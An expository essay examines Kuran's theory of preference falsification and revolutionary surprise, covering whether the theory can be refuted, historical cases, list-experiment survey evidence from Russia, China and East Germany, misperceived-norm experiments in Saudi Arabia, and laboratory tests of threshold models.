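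*Communication and Coordination in Social Networks* (Chwe 2000) shows that a network can help people coordinate because later joiners learn through it about earlier ones, and because it creates common knowledge among those who join at the same stage. A post on a shared page can create the common knowledge this model requires, since everyone who comments can see that the others have read it, whereas someone watching television at home can't see who else is watching.

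To separate the effect of numbers from that of logistics, researchers could show every user the same invitation, with the same time, place and travel arrangements, and randomly choose which users also see how many people have accepted. In the Hong Kong experiment, which came close to this design, news of a higher turnout made students less likely to take part.

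## Whether preference falsification can be refuted after the event

An opinion that someone has successfully hidden is harder to measure than the number of marchers or the reach of a television signal, and some critics suspect that this is the only reason Kuran's theory hasn't been refuted. Slee argues that we can diagnose preference falsification only after an uprising, because until then a nation of people hiding their anger looks exactly like a contented one.

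Suppose nobody in Norland or Sudland criticises the government. One day, a policeman in each country slaps a street trader. In Norland, crowds fill the capital and the government falls, which seems to show that Norlanders had secretly hated it. In Sudland, nothing happens. A believer in the theory can say that Sudlanders secretly hate their government too, but that this slap happened not to set off protests. The believer can say the same about any later incident, even if Sudland stays calm for another thirty years.

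The believer has relied on three ideas: a sudden shift proves people were hiding their preferences, calm may mean they are still hiding them, and the trigger can be so small that nobody can say which event should have started a revolt. If the theory includes all three, nothing that happens in either country can count against it.

In Kuran's model, hidden preferences can produce a sudden shift. But the crowd in Granovetter's model tips just as suddenly without anybody hiding anything, so a sudden shift alone doesn't prove that preferences were hidden.

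The idea that calm may conceal opposition does belong to the theory. In his 1989 paper, Kuran even proposes a measure of what calm conceals, which he calls revolutionary potential:

potential = (size of the possible shift − jump in expectations needed to start it) ÷ largest shift there could be.

Three of his hypothetical societies would look the same to an observer, because everyone publicly supports the government, but their potentials differ. In the first, no other level of support could last, so the potential is 0. In the second, the opposition would grow only if people expected its share to pass 50%, and it would then settle at 80%, so the potential is 0.3. In the third, the opposition would grow if people expected its share to pass 20%, and it would then win everybody over, so the potential is 0.8.

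The theory also allows small events to trigger large changes, which isn't a defect. Forecasters can't tell which skier will set off an avalanche, but they still make useful predictions by digging into the snow and testing how firmly its layers hold together. The equivalent for a society would be to measure private opinion before the event.

Slee thinks this wouldn't help, because preference falsification loses its explanatory power if we can observe a difference between the two nations. But it matters who can observe the difference. If a researcher found widespread opposition through a confidential survey, and the citizens and their government didn't know about it, a revolt would surprise them just as much. Slee also quotes Xavier Marquez, who finds it slightly absurd to ask whether Libyans ever "genuinely" supported Gaddafi, since their obedience came from threats, rewards and beliefs all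 at once. But the question is fairly clear if it means how they would have voted in a secret ballot.

Without a measurement of this kind, people can easily attribute any surprise to hidden preferences. In the secret ballot of 2016, Clinton received almost three million more votes than Trump, who won because of how the votes were spread across the states. Yet Kuran told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that if people's preferences were written on their foreheads, we would easily have seen that more of them were going to support Trump than Clinton.

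According to Kuran, his 1989 model rules out a revolution started by growing private discontent alone. That result depends on his assumption that nobody, however discontented, will speak up entirely alone. In his ten-person example from 1991, one person does, and a revolution begins if anger alone lowers the second person's threshold from 20 to 10. Evidence of a revolution caused purely by growing discontent would therefore refute the 1989 version of the theory but not the 1991 version, which allows such revolutions.

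### France, Russia and Iran

Kuran has good evidence from the time that the revolutions of 1789, 1917 and 1979 surprised people. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah left Iran, a CIA study described the country as an island of stability. In early 1917 Lenin told an audience in Switzerland that older men like himself wouldn't live to see Russia's great explosion. Two days before the Tsar fell, the Tsarina called the general strike in the capital a hooligan movement and thought colder weather would probably have kept everyone at home.

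The evidence that people had been hiding their preferences is much weaker. In France, cloth merchants, seasonal labourers and soldiers had obvious grievances before 1789, and such groups sometimes took to the streets. The police tolerated riots that stayed within known limits. Kuran says that nobody could see how many people would join a revolt once they felt safe. Apart from the grievances, his only evidence that people were ready to join is that they later revolted.

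Russians' grievances were also well known. Peasants wanted land, and soldiers hated their conditions. But observers didn't expect the regiments in Petrograd to disintegrate when they met the crowds. Kuran points out that the regiments that normally protected the Tsar were at the front, and that their replacements were mostly new recruits who were closer in mood to the civilians. He also notes that, by coincidence, people queuing for food, 20,000 locked-out workers, off-duty soldiers and women marching for Women's Day were all on the streets on 23 February. This explanation is plausible, but it hardly requires anyone to have hidden an opinion. People who complain openly but won't revolt until others do fit Granovetter's model just as well.

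Iran is Kuran's best case of preference falsification. When the Shah founded a new party four years before the revolution, most politically important Iranians rushed to join, and many later said they had resented it. Some senior officials criticised the Shah's lavish celebration of 2,500 years of monarchy, but only among family and close friends. Both examples fit if the accounts are true, but the accounts date from after the revolution. Kuran warns in a footnote that people who served a fallen regime have a strong incentive to say they did so only to avoid reprisals.

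Kuran explains the timing of the French and Iranian revolutions by saying that both governments had relaxed their repression. Louis XVI and his men had lost the will to repress, and the Shah, hoping to pre-empt pressure from President Carter over human rights, gave the press more freedom and allowed open trials for civilians brought before military tribunals. In the model, relaxing repression lowers people's thresholds. But nobody measured the thresholds, and the model could also have explained different events. If the Shah had become harsher and then fallen, we could say that his cruelty had turned private opinion against him. If he had relaxed repression and survived, we could say that too few Iranians had privately opposed him.

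A comparison with other countries would be a better test. Kuran criticises writers who blame the Iranian revolution on economic disappointment for ignoring Turkey, Brazil and India, where economic shocks caused severe hardship but no revolution. His own explanation needs the same check against governments that relaxed repression and didn't fall to a revolution. One example is Brazil's military government, which began to relax repression in the mid-1970s and handed over power in 1985.

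Kuran acknowledges that hindsight easily misleads. Once a revolution has exposed a society's conflicts, he writes, almost any writer can construct an explanation "consistent with almost any social theory". He cites experiments in which people who knew how events had turned out overestimated what they and others could have foreseen. Training reduced the error but didn't remove it. People who took part in a revolution also say they lost faith in the old regime earlier than they did, because it is prudent to say so afterwards. Similarly, more people claim to have voted for the winner of an election than actually did.

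These warnings apply to Kuran's theory as much as to its competitors, because newly exposed conflicts will seem to confirm it too. The theory also implies that people will misreport their old opinions when a new regime makes this advantageous, which is a reason to distrust much of the testimony in its favour. Kuran admires Tocqueville for relying almost entirely on documents written before 1789. The equivalent evidence for hidden opposition would be diaries, private letters and informers' reports from before the event.

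### The refutation Kuran offers

In *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*, Kuran (1995) says a model that successfully predicts when and where revolutions occur would prove him wrong. He still thinks researchers can identify in advance which countries are relatively vulnerable.

The shorter the list of vulnerable countries, the more this concedes. Kuran's *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise* (Project Syndicate, 2011), written during the Arab Spring, argues that unforeseen uprisings are possible wherever repression keeps people from expressing their political preferences openly. That covers dozens of countries, most of which have no uprising in any given year, so continued calm in one of them is not evidence against his theory.

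The 1995 condition makes it possible to falsify the claim that revolutions will keep surprising us, but it is a poor test of whether hidden preferences are the reason. *Large predictions in history* (2013) gives several other reasons why forecasts fail, none of which requires anyone to misrepresent an opinion. Outcomes depend on the details of the starting conditions and on unique events, such as the exceptionally cold winter of 1812, without which Napoleon's march on Moscow might have succeeded. People also act deliberately to prevent what would otherwise have happened.

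Suppose we think Kuran's explanation and one of these others are equally likely to be right, and each implies a 95% chance that forecasters will miss the next revolution. If they do miss it, we should still think the two explanations equally likely, and ten more missed revolutions wouldn't change that.

A successful prediction could be just as hard to interpret. Researchers might confidentially measure private opinion in twenty dictatorships and use the results to predict correctly which of them would have a revolution the following year. By Kuran's condition this would refute him, but it would also be the best evidence so far that hidden preferences matter. In 1989 Kuran himself hoped that work at the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, might soon make it possible to track revolutionary potential and so predict revolutions better. Kuran and Romero (2019) still say in *The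 Logic of Revolutions* that revolutions are typically unforeseeable because key influences on the decision to protest are unobservable.

The condition would therefore work better if it specified what information the model may use. A model that predicted the timing of revolutions from public information alone would show that forecasters don't need to know hidden preferences.

Kuran also mentions in the 1989 paper that announcing a country's high revolutionary potential might start a revolution or prompt the government to prevent one. A forecaster whose predicted revolution never came could always claim that the warning had led the government to prevent it. Researchers can rule out this excuse by sealing dated forecasts and opening them only after the forecast period has ended.

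### Collins, Tilly and Portes

Kuran's 1995 article appeared in an *American Journal of Sociology* symposium on prediction. Another contributor, the sociologist Randall Collins, argued that prediction is possible with the right theory and accurate data, and gave his own forecast of the Soviet collapse as an example.

Edward Tiryakian (1995) suggested on a mailing list that readers who checked what Collins had published before 1990 might question how much of a prediction it was. Sanderson (1995) replied that Collins had predicted the collapse in an essay written around 1980 and published in 1986, on the grounds that the Soviet empire was overextended. But Sanderson thought Collins might have been lucky. To find out, we would need to know which other empires were equally overextended and what happened to them.

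Even a well-founded forecast of the Soviet collapse wouldn't quite meet Kuran's condition, because overextension doesn't explain why crowds filled Leipzig in October 1989 rather than a year earlier. In a later essay for History News Network, Collins distinguishes "tipping point" revolutions, in which peaceful crowds persist and grow until the authorities give way, from revolutions caused by state breakdown. A theory could predict state breakdowns well even if tipping points remained unpredictable.

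Charles Tilly, the third main contributor, objected to looking for one model that fits every revolution, and wanted sociologists to trace the causes within each sequence of events. In a 1993 book that *Charles Tilly's Revolutionary Process Theory* quotes, he says that revolutions resemble traffic jams more than solar eclipses. Traffic jams differ in form and severity and happen for a number of reasons. If he is right, nobody will ever build the model that would refute Kuran, whether or not people hide their preferences. The comparison is more encouraging for Kuran's claim about vulnerable countries, because traffic engineers often know which junctions will be jammed on a Friday evening, even though they don't know which driver will brake first.

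Alejandro Portes, who commented on all three articles, noted that sociologists had explained past revolutions persuasively but were much less successful at predicting new ones. He recalled Trotsky's account of Vienna in 1848, where the workers were brave enough to defeat the old order but not organised enough to replace it. A forecaster who knew everything the Viennese privately wanted still couldn't have worked out from that who would end up in power.

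Jack Goldstone was more optimistic. In a book published the same year, he argued that scholars could and should have foreseen the revolutions of 1989, as Chazel (2003) reports in *De la question de l'imprévisibilité des révolutions*. In his view, specialists on the region had the data but didn't work with specialists on revolutions, who could have interpreted them. His model has three conditions: the state is losing control of its resources and its ability to secure obedience, elites are turning against the state and one another, and a large part of the population is available for protest. Chazel accepts that a country that meets all three has moved towards a revolutionary situation, but says that too much remains uncertain to predict one, especially whether people will mobilise. Kuran makes a similar concession about vulnerable countries.

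### Explaining without predicting

Chazel concludes that sociologists should explain revolutions and stop trying to predict them. Political scientists had a similar debate after the Arab uprisings. Howard and Walters (2014), in *Explaining the Unexpected*, agree that nobody can expect scholars to predict such extraordinary events, but argue that scholars were also badly prepared to explain them. Specialists on Eastern Europe before 1989 and on the Arab world before 2011 had concentrated on why these regions hadn't developed like Western Europe and the United States. Specialists on the Arab world had focused too heavily on the prospects for democracy and the obstacles to it.

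This suggests that scholars may have been surprised because they were looking elsewhere, not because citizens were hiding much. Egyptian textile workers, for example, had been striking openly since 2006. When signs of discontent were public, scholars' failure to notice them isn't evidence of preference falsification.

*Response to Howard and Walters* (2014) argues that surprise is inherent in politics and that explaining events is fundamentally different from predicting them. Scholars can trace an uprising's motives, networks and leaders afterwards, but this will never let them foresee the next one.

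The distinction between explaining an event and predicting it is reasonable, but it can be used to excuse too much. Kurzman points out that an explanation implies we would have expected the event if we had recognised its causes at the time. An engineer who blames a bridge's collapse on a cracked beam needn't have known about the crack beforehand or be able to predict when the next bridge will fall. But if equally cracked beams hold up as well as sound ones, the engineer is wrong. Explanations based on hidden preferences should be tested in the same way.

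### What forecasting models have achieved

Since 1995, researchers have built statistical models that could in principle meet Kuran's condition. The best known comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the US government. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), Goldstone and his colleagues reported that their model could distinguish, two years ahead and with more than 80% accuracy, countries that became unstable between 1955 and 2003 from those that stayed stable. The model used only four facts about each country: its type of government, infant mortality, armed conflict in neighbouring countries, and whether the state discriminated against minorities.

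None of these facts describes anyone's private opinion, so hidden preferences don't prevent every kind of political forecast. But that instability was mostly civil wars and reversals of democracy, while Kuran's theory is about mass defections from a government that looks secure.

An accuracy of 80% is also less useful than it sounds when the event is rare. Suppose 5 of 165 countries are about to become unstable, and a model correctly classifies 80% of the unstable countries and 80% of the stable ones. It flags 4 of the 5, but also 32 of the 160 that will stay stable, so only one in nine of the flagged countries will become unstable. Such a model is good for identifying vulnerable countries, but it comes nowhere near predicting when and where instability will occur.

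Erica Chenoweth and Jay Ulfelder came closer to Kuran's subject in *Can Structural Conditions Explain the Onset of Nonviolent Uprisings?* (2017). They compared models based on grievances, modernisation, the resources available to protesters, and political opportunities. The political-opportunity model performed best on data it hadn't been fitted to. Their forecasts of the major nonviolent uprisings of 2011 and 2012 had mixed results. They concluded that explanations should emphasise people's choices more and structural conditions less.

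So far, the successes and failures of models match what Kuran said they could and couldn't do. *The Tipping Point in Regime Collapse* (Moghaddam 2024) still describes the tipping point as sudden and hard to predict, even for those leading the revolution. But this record also fits Chenoweth and Ulfelder's emphasis on people's choices and Tilly's comparison of revolutions to traffic jams. A more informative test would be to add a measure of hidden opposition to a model like the Task Force's and see whether the forecasts improved.

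### Whether people revealed their opinions or changed them

The main rival explanation for a sudden shift is that private opinion itself changed. Chazel criticises Kuran for treating private preferences as fixed, and gives the Leipzig demonstrations as a counterexample. In October and early November 1989 the marchers clearly wanted a democratic East Germany. From late November, before the make-up of the crowd had changed much, they turned towards unification with West Germany, and their slogan changed from "We are the people" to "We are one people".

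A defender of Kuran could reply that the marchers had always wanted unification and only now dared to say so. But they may instead have liked the idea all along and thought it impossible until the Berlin Wall opened. In that case they had neither hidden their preference nor changed it. We can't tell from the slogans which explanation is right. Unless someone recorded private opinion earlier, we can describe any new demand as one that people had been hiding.

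Kuran's account of Iran mixes the two explanations. Kuran says that a revolutionary leader's tasks include moulding private preferences, and that Khomeini was brilliant at persuading people from nearly every part of Iranian society that Islamic rule would serve them better than the Shah's. Someone Khomeini persuaded in 1978 wasn't revealing a long-held opinion. Kuran doesn't estimate how many Iranians were in this position.

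Other rival explanations don't depend on private opinion. A government may fall because it can no longer pay or command its soldiers, so people who had always opposed it openly now succeed. In East Germany, as Chazel recounts, the economist Albert Hirschman thought emigration mattered. Leaving for the West had long been an outlet for discontent, but in 1989 so many people left, and so publicly, that those who wanted to stay began to demand change.

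To choose between these explanations, researchers need to have measured private opinion before the event, by methods that protect people who answer honestly. With such measurements, any of the following would count against preference falsification as the explanation:

- Just before an uprising, protected answers show hardly more opposition than open ones. Just afterwards, protected answers show much more.
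- Private opponents of the government join no sooner than its private supporters. In Kuran's 1989 model everyone faces the same social pressures, so people join strictly in order of how much they favour the opposition. Real people face different pressures, but in a large group the pattern should still be visible.
- When governments relax repression to a similar degree, open opposition grows no faster where there was a lot of hidden opposition than where there was little.
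- Sudden shifts are as common in societies where open and protected answers agree as in those where they differ widely.
- Adding protected answers to a forecasting model that uses only public information doesn't improve its predictions, even over many countries and years.

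## Measuring hidden preferences before anything happens

To test whether hidden preferences explain an uprising, researchers need a measure of private opinion taken before it began. People who lie to their neighbours about their views may also lie to a pollster, so political scientists mostly use list experiments instead of direct questions.

### A list experiment in numbers

In January 2015, 86% of Russians told pollsters they supported Vladimir Putin. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017) tested whether these answers were sincere in *Is Putin's popularity real?* They divided about 1,600 people at random into two groups. One group saw the names of three politicians: Vladimir Zhirinovsky, Gennady Zyuganov and Sergei Mironov. The other saw the same three names and Putin's. Everyone said how many they supported, but not which ones.

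The first group supported 1.11 politicians on average and the second 1.92. The lists were assigned at random, so both groups should have supported the first three politicians about equally. The extra 0.81 therefore came from support for Putin, which means about 81% of people supported him. The five-point gap between this estimate and the direct answer was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that Putin's popularity was mostly real.

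The 81% is much less precise than it looks, with a 95% confidence interval from 70% to 91%. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, explain why. If N people take part and half of them see the longer list, the variance of the estimate is

[p(1 − p) + 4V + 4C] ÷ (N − 1).

Here p is the true share of people to whom the sensitive item applies, V is the variance of the count for the other items, and C is the covariance between that count and the sensitive item. With p at 0.5 and typical values of V and C, the bracket comes to 0.25 + 3 + 0.1 = 3.35. So about 90% of the noise comes from people's differing views on the other items, which the researchers aren't studying. With 2,000 respondents, the standard error is 4.1 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for a direct question. A list experiment would need 28,000 people to be as precise as a direct question put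 to 2,000.

A list experiment's extra noise is worth accepting only if people misreport a lot. With 1,000 respondents, a direct question usually comes closer to the truth unless misreporting shifts its result by more than 5.6 points, according to the paper's *Errata*. A study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting misreporting only if the shift is more than 16 points. Of the 264 list experiments that Blair and colleagues reviewed, 98 were so small that a direct question would probably have done better.

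Researchers can halve the variance of the estimate by giving everyone two lists and adding the sensitive item to only one of them. In a study of an American ballot measure, combining the list responses with the known vote totals reduced the variance by 88%. Dictatorships seldom publish accurate vote totals, so researchers can rarely use this second method there.

A list also fails to hide people's views when they give the lowest or highest possible answer. A Russian who supports none of the four politicians has to answer zero, which reveals that they don't support Putin, so they may say one instead. If 5% of the people who saw Putin's name did this, the list would overstate his support by five points. Someone who answers four admits to everything on the list, which matters if one of the items is taking a bribe. Researchers usually address this by choosing the other items so that few people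 would accept all of them or reject all of them. This is hard with Russian politicians, because most of them are unpopular, but Frye and his colleagues found little evidence that the problem had distorted their results.

### Putin, Castro and Brezhnev

The researchers repeated the experiment between 2020 and 2022 (*Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023). During that period, the opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned and then jailed, and Russia invaded Ukraine. In 2020 and 2021, Putin's support was 9 to 23 percentage points lower in the list estimates than when people were asked directly, which seems to show that many Russians had begun to hide their opposition.

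However, the researchers also made lists for people whom Russians could safely dislike, such as Fidel Castro and the former Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev. Estimates of support from these placebo lists should have matched the direct answers, but most were lower by about as much as Putin's.

| Person and date | Direct question | List | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, January 2015 | 86% | 81% | −5 |
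| Castro, 2015 | 60% | 51% | −9 |
| Castro, March 2021 | 56% | 34% | −22 |
| Putin, June 2021 (two lists) | 69% | 46%, 48% | −23, −21 |
| Brezhnev, June 2021 | 61% | 39% | −22 |
| Pavel Grudinin, June 2021 | 30% | 18% | −12 |
| Navalny, February 2021 (two lists) | 20% | 21%, 15% | +1, −5 |
| Putin, June 2022 | 84% | 63% | −21 |
| Castro, June 2022 | 54% | 40% | −14 |

The most likely explanation is that people undercount, especially on longer lists, which researchers call artificial deflation. Fear is an unlikely explanation because Russians would have to have been about as afraid to admit disliking Castro as to admit disliking Putin.

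Subtracting Castro's gap from Putin's would not reliably correct for this, because the error clearly varies from politician to politician. Navalny's support, for example, hardly fell. One theory is that careless answers pull every estimate towards 50%. That would explain why Putin's figure fell, but Castro's should then have barely moved and Grudinin's should have risen. In *Endogenous Popularity*, Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues (2022) found an error in the opposite direction when they used a similar list online.

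Frye and colleagues think Putin is probably about as popular as the polls suggest, though they can't rule out some falsification. They recommend placebo lists for every such study and say they might otherwise have made strong, badly mistaken claims about hidden opposition.

Lists may be more reliable for tracking change. Between June 2021 and June 2022, Putin's support rose by about 15 points on both the direct question and the lists. If people undercounted to the same extent in both years, his real support rose by about that much too.

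### How large the gap usually is

Blair and colleagues gathered every list experiment they could find up to the end of 2017, published or not, and compared the results with answers to direct questions. On most topics, the average gap was below 10 points. To their surprise, they found almost no sign that people were hiding prejudice about race, religion or sexual orientation.

Dictatorships were the main exception. People overstated their support for authoritarian regimes by an average of 14 points across 21 experiments, and understated their opposition by 8 points across 13. The gap varied widely between settings. The corrected estimates imply that about half of comparable studies would find support overstated by between 4.5 and 23.9 points.

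The researchers argue that people misreport only when four conditions hold: they have someone in mind, such as the interviewer or the police; they think that person could learn their answer; they think that person prefers a particular answer; and they expect to suffer for giving a different one. All four are plausible for a question about the president in a police state, but if any is missing, a direct question may get honest answers.

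Undercounting would make support in dictatorships look more exaggerated than it is and leave some hidden opposition undetected. If the true gap were the same for both kinds of question, and undercounting lowered every list estimate equally, averages of 14 and 8 would imply a true gap of 11 points and an undercount of 3. This is only a rough guess, because the two sets of experiments asked different questions in different places. Unpublished null results may also make the averages too high. Many scholars told Blair and colleagues that they had found nothing with a list experiment and hadn't tried to publish it.

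Studies of trust in China's central government show how much the measured gap can depend on the survey. Wenfang Tang found a gap of only 4 points in face-to-face interviews in 2012 and 2013. Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, used an online survey and found gaps of 16 to 22 points on four measures of support for the regime. Another online study found a gap of 28 points. Since online samples in China tend to be younger and better educated, we can't tell how much of the increase comes from growing fear and how much from the change in method.

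Nicholson and Huang (2022), in *Making the List*, surveyed 1,602 Chinese internet users in 2018. Participants said how many of the groups on a list they trusted: neighbours, colleagues or schoolmates, drug users, and the police. For some participants the list also included the central government, and for others it included their local government. Trust in the central government was 90.4% when participants were asked directly and 76.7% when estimated from the list responses. For local government, the figures were 72.3% and 67%.

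The gap was smaller for local government, although both versions had five items. If undercounting depended only on the length of the list, it should have lowered both estimates equally, so the difference suggests that some of the gap for the central government was real. But the margin of error for local government was more than 17 points, so the difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance.

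The same survey found a much larger gap on a more dangerous question, China's recent abolition of presidential term limits. Among people who took a side when asked directly, 59.6% supported the change, but the list estimate of their support was about 37%. The margin of error was again too wide to establish that most people opposed it. But the contrast with trust in the central government suggests that hidden opposition varies a lot between issues, even within one country.

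More recent work hasn't settled how large the gap is between expressed and private support. In *What We Know About Public Opinion in China* (2025), Truex concludes that expressed support for the regime is extremely high but probably exaggerated.

It also matters who is hiding their views. Nicholson and Huang found that people with high incomes overstated their trust in both levels of government, while people with low incomes didn't. Robinson and Tannenberg found the most self-censorship among groups that included the wealthy and city dwellers. If these people keep quiet because they have more to lose, they probably also have higher thresholds and would be among the last to join a protest. Public calm could then be very stable despite a large gap between private and stated views.

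### East German youth before 1989

East Germany surveyed its young people and kept the results secret. Its Central Institute for Youth Research ran several hundred surveys of students, apprentices and young workers between 1966 and 1990, according to *Opium for the Masses*. To persuade people that their answers were anonymous, researchers handed out unmarked questionnaires to whole groups, such as a lecture class, and collected them in a sealed urn.

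The institute surveyed 3,564 people in eight districts between November 1988 and February 1989, less than a year before the Berlin Wall fell. Their average age was 23. About 64% said they were largely or fully convinced of the Marxist-Leninist worldview, 66% said political power was exercised in ways consistent with their views, and 78% felt closely attached to East Germany.

A third of these young people were therefore willing to disagree in writing with how the country was run, which hardly anyone did in public. That is good evidence of hidden opposition. But if the other two-thirds were honest, many of the young people who turned against the system in 1989 must have changed their minds within the year, so Kuran's account can't explain the whole upheaval.

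Respondents may not have answered honestly, since a sealed urn can't reassure someone who distrusts the people holding it. Their support may also have been shallow. Only 16% said they were fully convinced of Marxism-Leninism, while 48% chose "largely", which is a safe answer for someone with doubts. Someone could also feel attached to East Germany and still join the early Leipzig marchers, who wanted to make the country democratic.

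One survey can't show whether young people had held these opinions for years or had recently changed them. Answers to the same question across the institute's surveys could help:

- If support was already this low in the 1970s, many young people had been hiding their opposition for a long time.
- If it fell during the 1980s while public behaviour stayed the same, young people changed their minds first and then hid the change.
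- If it held up until autumn 1989 and then collapsed, they changed their minds during the event, and the cascade revealed little that had been there before.

The first two patterns would both support Kuran's account of 1989, because in each case the opposition existed before the crowds did. Under the second, a survey from 1980 would also have been useless for forecasting 1989. Even a clear trend would describe only the young, since the authorities didn't allow the institute to survey anyone else.

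### Telling people that others agree

Hidden agreement can produce a cascade only if people act differently once they learn about it. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) tested this in Saudi Arabia, where few married women worked outside the home and husbands usually had the final say on whether their wives did.

Researchers brought together 500 married men aged 18 to 35, in groups of 30 from the same part of Riyadh. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers paid the men for accurately guessing how many others in their group agreed, but about three-quarters guessed too low.

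The researchers told a random half of the men the true number in their group. Each man then chose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching app. About 32% of the men who were told the number chose the app, compared with 23% of those who weren't. The whole increase came from men who had underestimated the others' support.

Three to five months later, 16% of the informed men said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the others. For job interviews, the figures were 6% and 1%. The study found no statistically significant difference in how many wives had such a job, but it was too small to rule out an effect.

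In a second experiment, a survey company offered about 300 Saudi women a choice between a day's work from home and better-paid work interviewing people in shopping malls. Telling some of them how many men supported women's work raised the share choosing the mall work from 18% to 33%, and the share who turned up to do it from 15% to 26%.

The information might have changed the opinions of the men in Riyadh, rather than making them feel free to act on opinions they already held. The researchers can't rule this out because they didn't ask for the men's opinions again. But the effect was the same size among men who had supported women working from the start, so persuasion probably doesn't explain most of it.

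The Saudi results also show a limit of list experiments, which can detect views people hide from surveyors but not views they simply don't discuss with each other. In a national survey of about 1,500 men, 82% supported women working when asked directly and 80% did in a list experiment, so the men were willing to tell surveyors what they thought. But 92% of them underestimated how many others agreed with them. They rarely discussed the subject with friends and relatives, and the men who discussed it least made the largest errors.

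Researchers therefore need to measure both whether people misreport their own opinions and whether they misjudge other people's, which is called pluralistic ignorance. The Saudi men misjudged others' opinions but did not misreport their own.

Later studies have repeated parts of the Saudi work. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* surveyed students at King Saud University and largely reproduced the finding that people underestimate support for women working. The pattern was markedly different for questions about how a mother's job affects her family, so people can misjudge others' views on one question but not on a closely related one. The survey didn't test whether correcting the students' misperceptions would change their behavior.

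A discussant at the World Bank noted that people misperceive gender norms in many countries with very different policies, but asked what could be done where people perceive those norms accurately. A project in India could show whether correcting men's beliefs also affects employment. J-PAL's *The Impact of Correcting Men's Misperceptions of Beliefs about Gender* reports a sample of 25,000 married couples, which should be enough to detect effects that a study of 500 men would miss.

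Discussing a subject openly can also make people less likely to act. In *Coupling Labor Supply Decisions* (2025), Lowe and McKelway gave one spouse in each of several Indian couples a ticket that let the wife enrol in a weaving job. Telling the other spouse about the ticket had no effect on enrolment, and adding a discussion between the couple halved it. Experts had predicted that more women would enrol if the other spouse knew about the ticket and the couple discussed it. These findings don't contradict the Saudi result, because the experiment didn't correct anyone's beliefs about public opinion.

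None of these experiments showed a cascade. The Saudi researchers told men how many others supported women's work, whereas in a cascade people would learn this from one another's actions. Neighbours who had heard nothing from the researchers would have to notice that more wives were looking for work and encourage their own wives to do the same. Months later, the informed men still thought that more of their neighbours supported women's work, so their beliefs lasted long enough for this to happen.

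### From a measured gap to a forecast

A gap between private and public opinion shows roughly how many people might join a movement without changing their minds, but not how many will. Suppose two countries of 100 people each have 30 hidden opponents of the government. A perfect list experiment would give an estimate of 30% in both. In the first country, the opponents' thresholds run from 0 to 29, with one person at each, so all 30 eventually speak out. In the second, one opponent has a threshold of 0 and the other 29 each wait for five people, so only one speaks out.

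Large gaps are also much more common than uprisings. Suppose we follow 100 dictatorships for ten years, and 20 of the resulting 1,000 country-years contain an uprising. Suppose also that the gap is large in half of all country-years, but in 16 of the 20 with an uprising. The chance of an uprising is then 3.2% in a year with a large gap and 0.8% in a year with a small one. That fourfold difference would be strong evidence for Kuran's theory, but someone who predicted an uprising every time the gap was large would be wrong about 97% of the time.

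A better forecast would combine the gap with people's beliefs about one another and their thresholds. Asking about thresholds directly is risky in a dictatorship, but researchers could use a list experiment. The sensitive item might be "I would join a protest if 10,000 others did", and the number would vary between groups of respondents. Researchers could then compare the groups to estimate the distribution of thresholds without exposing anybody.

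Testing five crowd sizes with 2,000 people each would take 10,000 respondents, and each estimate would still have a standard error of about four points. That is too imprecise for a population like Granovetter's bell-curve crowd, where a one-point shift in thresholds decided the outcome.

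## How well the models predict when their inputs are known

Threshold models have, on the whole, predicted well in laboratory experiments, where researchers set the payoffs themselves and so don't have to estimate what people stand to gain or lose by acting. If the models failed under these conditions, better surveys wouldn't fix them.

### Blue and green societies

Andreoni and colleagues divided 1,020 students into 54 societies, nearly all with 20 members. In each round everyone chose blue or green, and the researchers paired members at random. At first everyone earned more by choosing blue, so blue became the norm. From then on, each person had some chance in every round of switching to a higher reward for green, until everyone preferred green. The participants knew how fast this would happen, so a society couldn't stay blue merely because its members thought the others still liked blue.

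Partners who chose different colours paid a penalty, which grew with the number of people in the society who had chosen the other colour. The first person to try green therefore paid the most. Let b be what a person gains by choosing the colour they prefer, and p the largest possible penalty. In a simple version of the game, the penalty is p times the share of people choosing the other colour. If a share q has moved to green, someone who picks green meets a blue player with probability 1 − q and then pays p(1 − q), so green costs p(1 − q)² on average. Blue costs pq² on average. Green becomes worthwhile when b covers the difference between the two, which happens once q reaches

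tipping point = 0.5 − 0.5 × b/p.

The researchers chose b and p, so they knew each society's tipping point in advance. The tipping point is 30% when b is 40% of p, and 43% when b is 14% of p.

A society can reach its tipping point only if some people switch before switching benefits them. In the model, they do so because they think they can make the change happen sooner. If a person expects to bring it forward by γ rounds, their threshold is 0.5 − 0.5(1 + γ)b/p. Someone with a γ of 2 would go first if the tipping point were 30%, but would wait for 29% of the others to switch if it were 43%. Using plausible guesses about γ, the researchers calculated that societies with tipping points below 35% would almost always change, and that the chance of change would quickly fall to zero above that.

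| What the researchers varied | Tipping point | Societies that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Participants set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Smaller society | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Faster feedback about others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |
| Reward for early movers | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Information on preferences in other societies | 43% | 4 of 6 |
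| Poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |

The 96% success rate refers to the first four rows, where the model was right about 23 of 24 societies. Half of those 24 societies changed, so someone who made the same prediction for every society would have been right about only 12. The model was wrong about one society, which had a tipping point of 23% and stayed blue.

This is the best result for any threshold model in this literature, but the test was easier than it sounds. The final predictions used values of γ fitted to the participants' behaviour, although the model also did well when the researchers fitted it to half of the conditions and predicted the rest. The researchers also set tipping points well away from 35%, so any cut-off between 30% and 43% would have classified those 18 societies equally well. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a boundary exists, but it doesn't locate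 it precisely.

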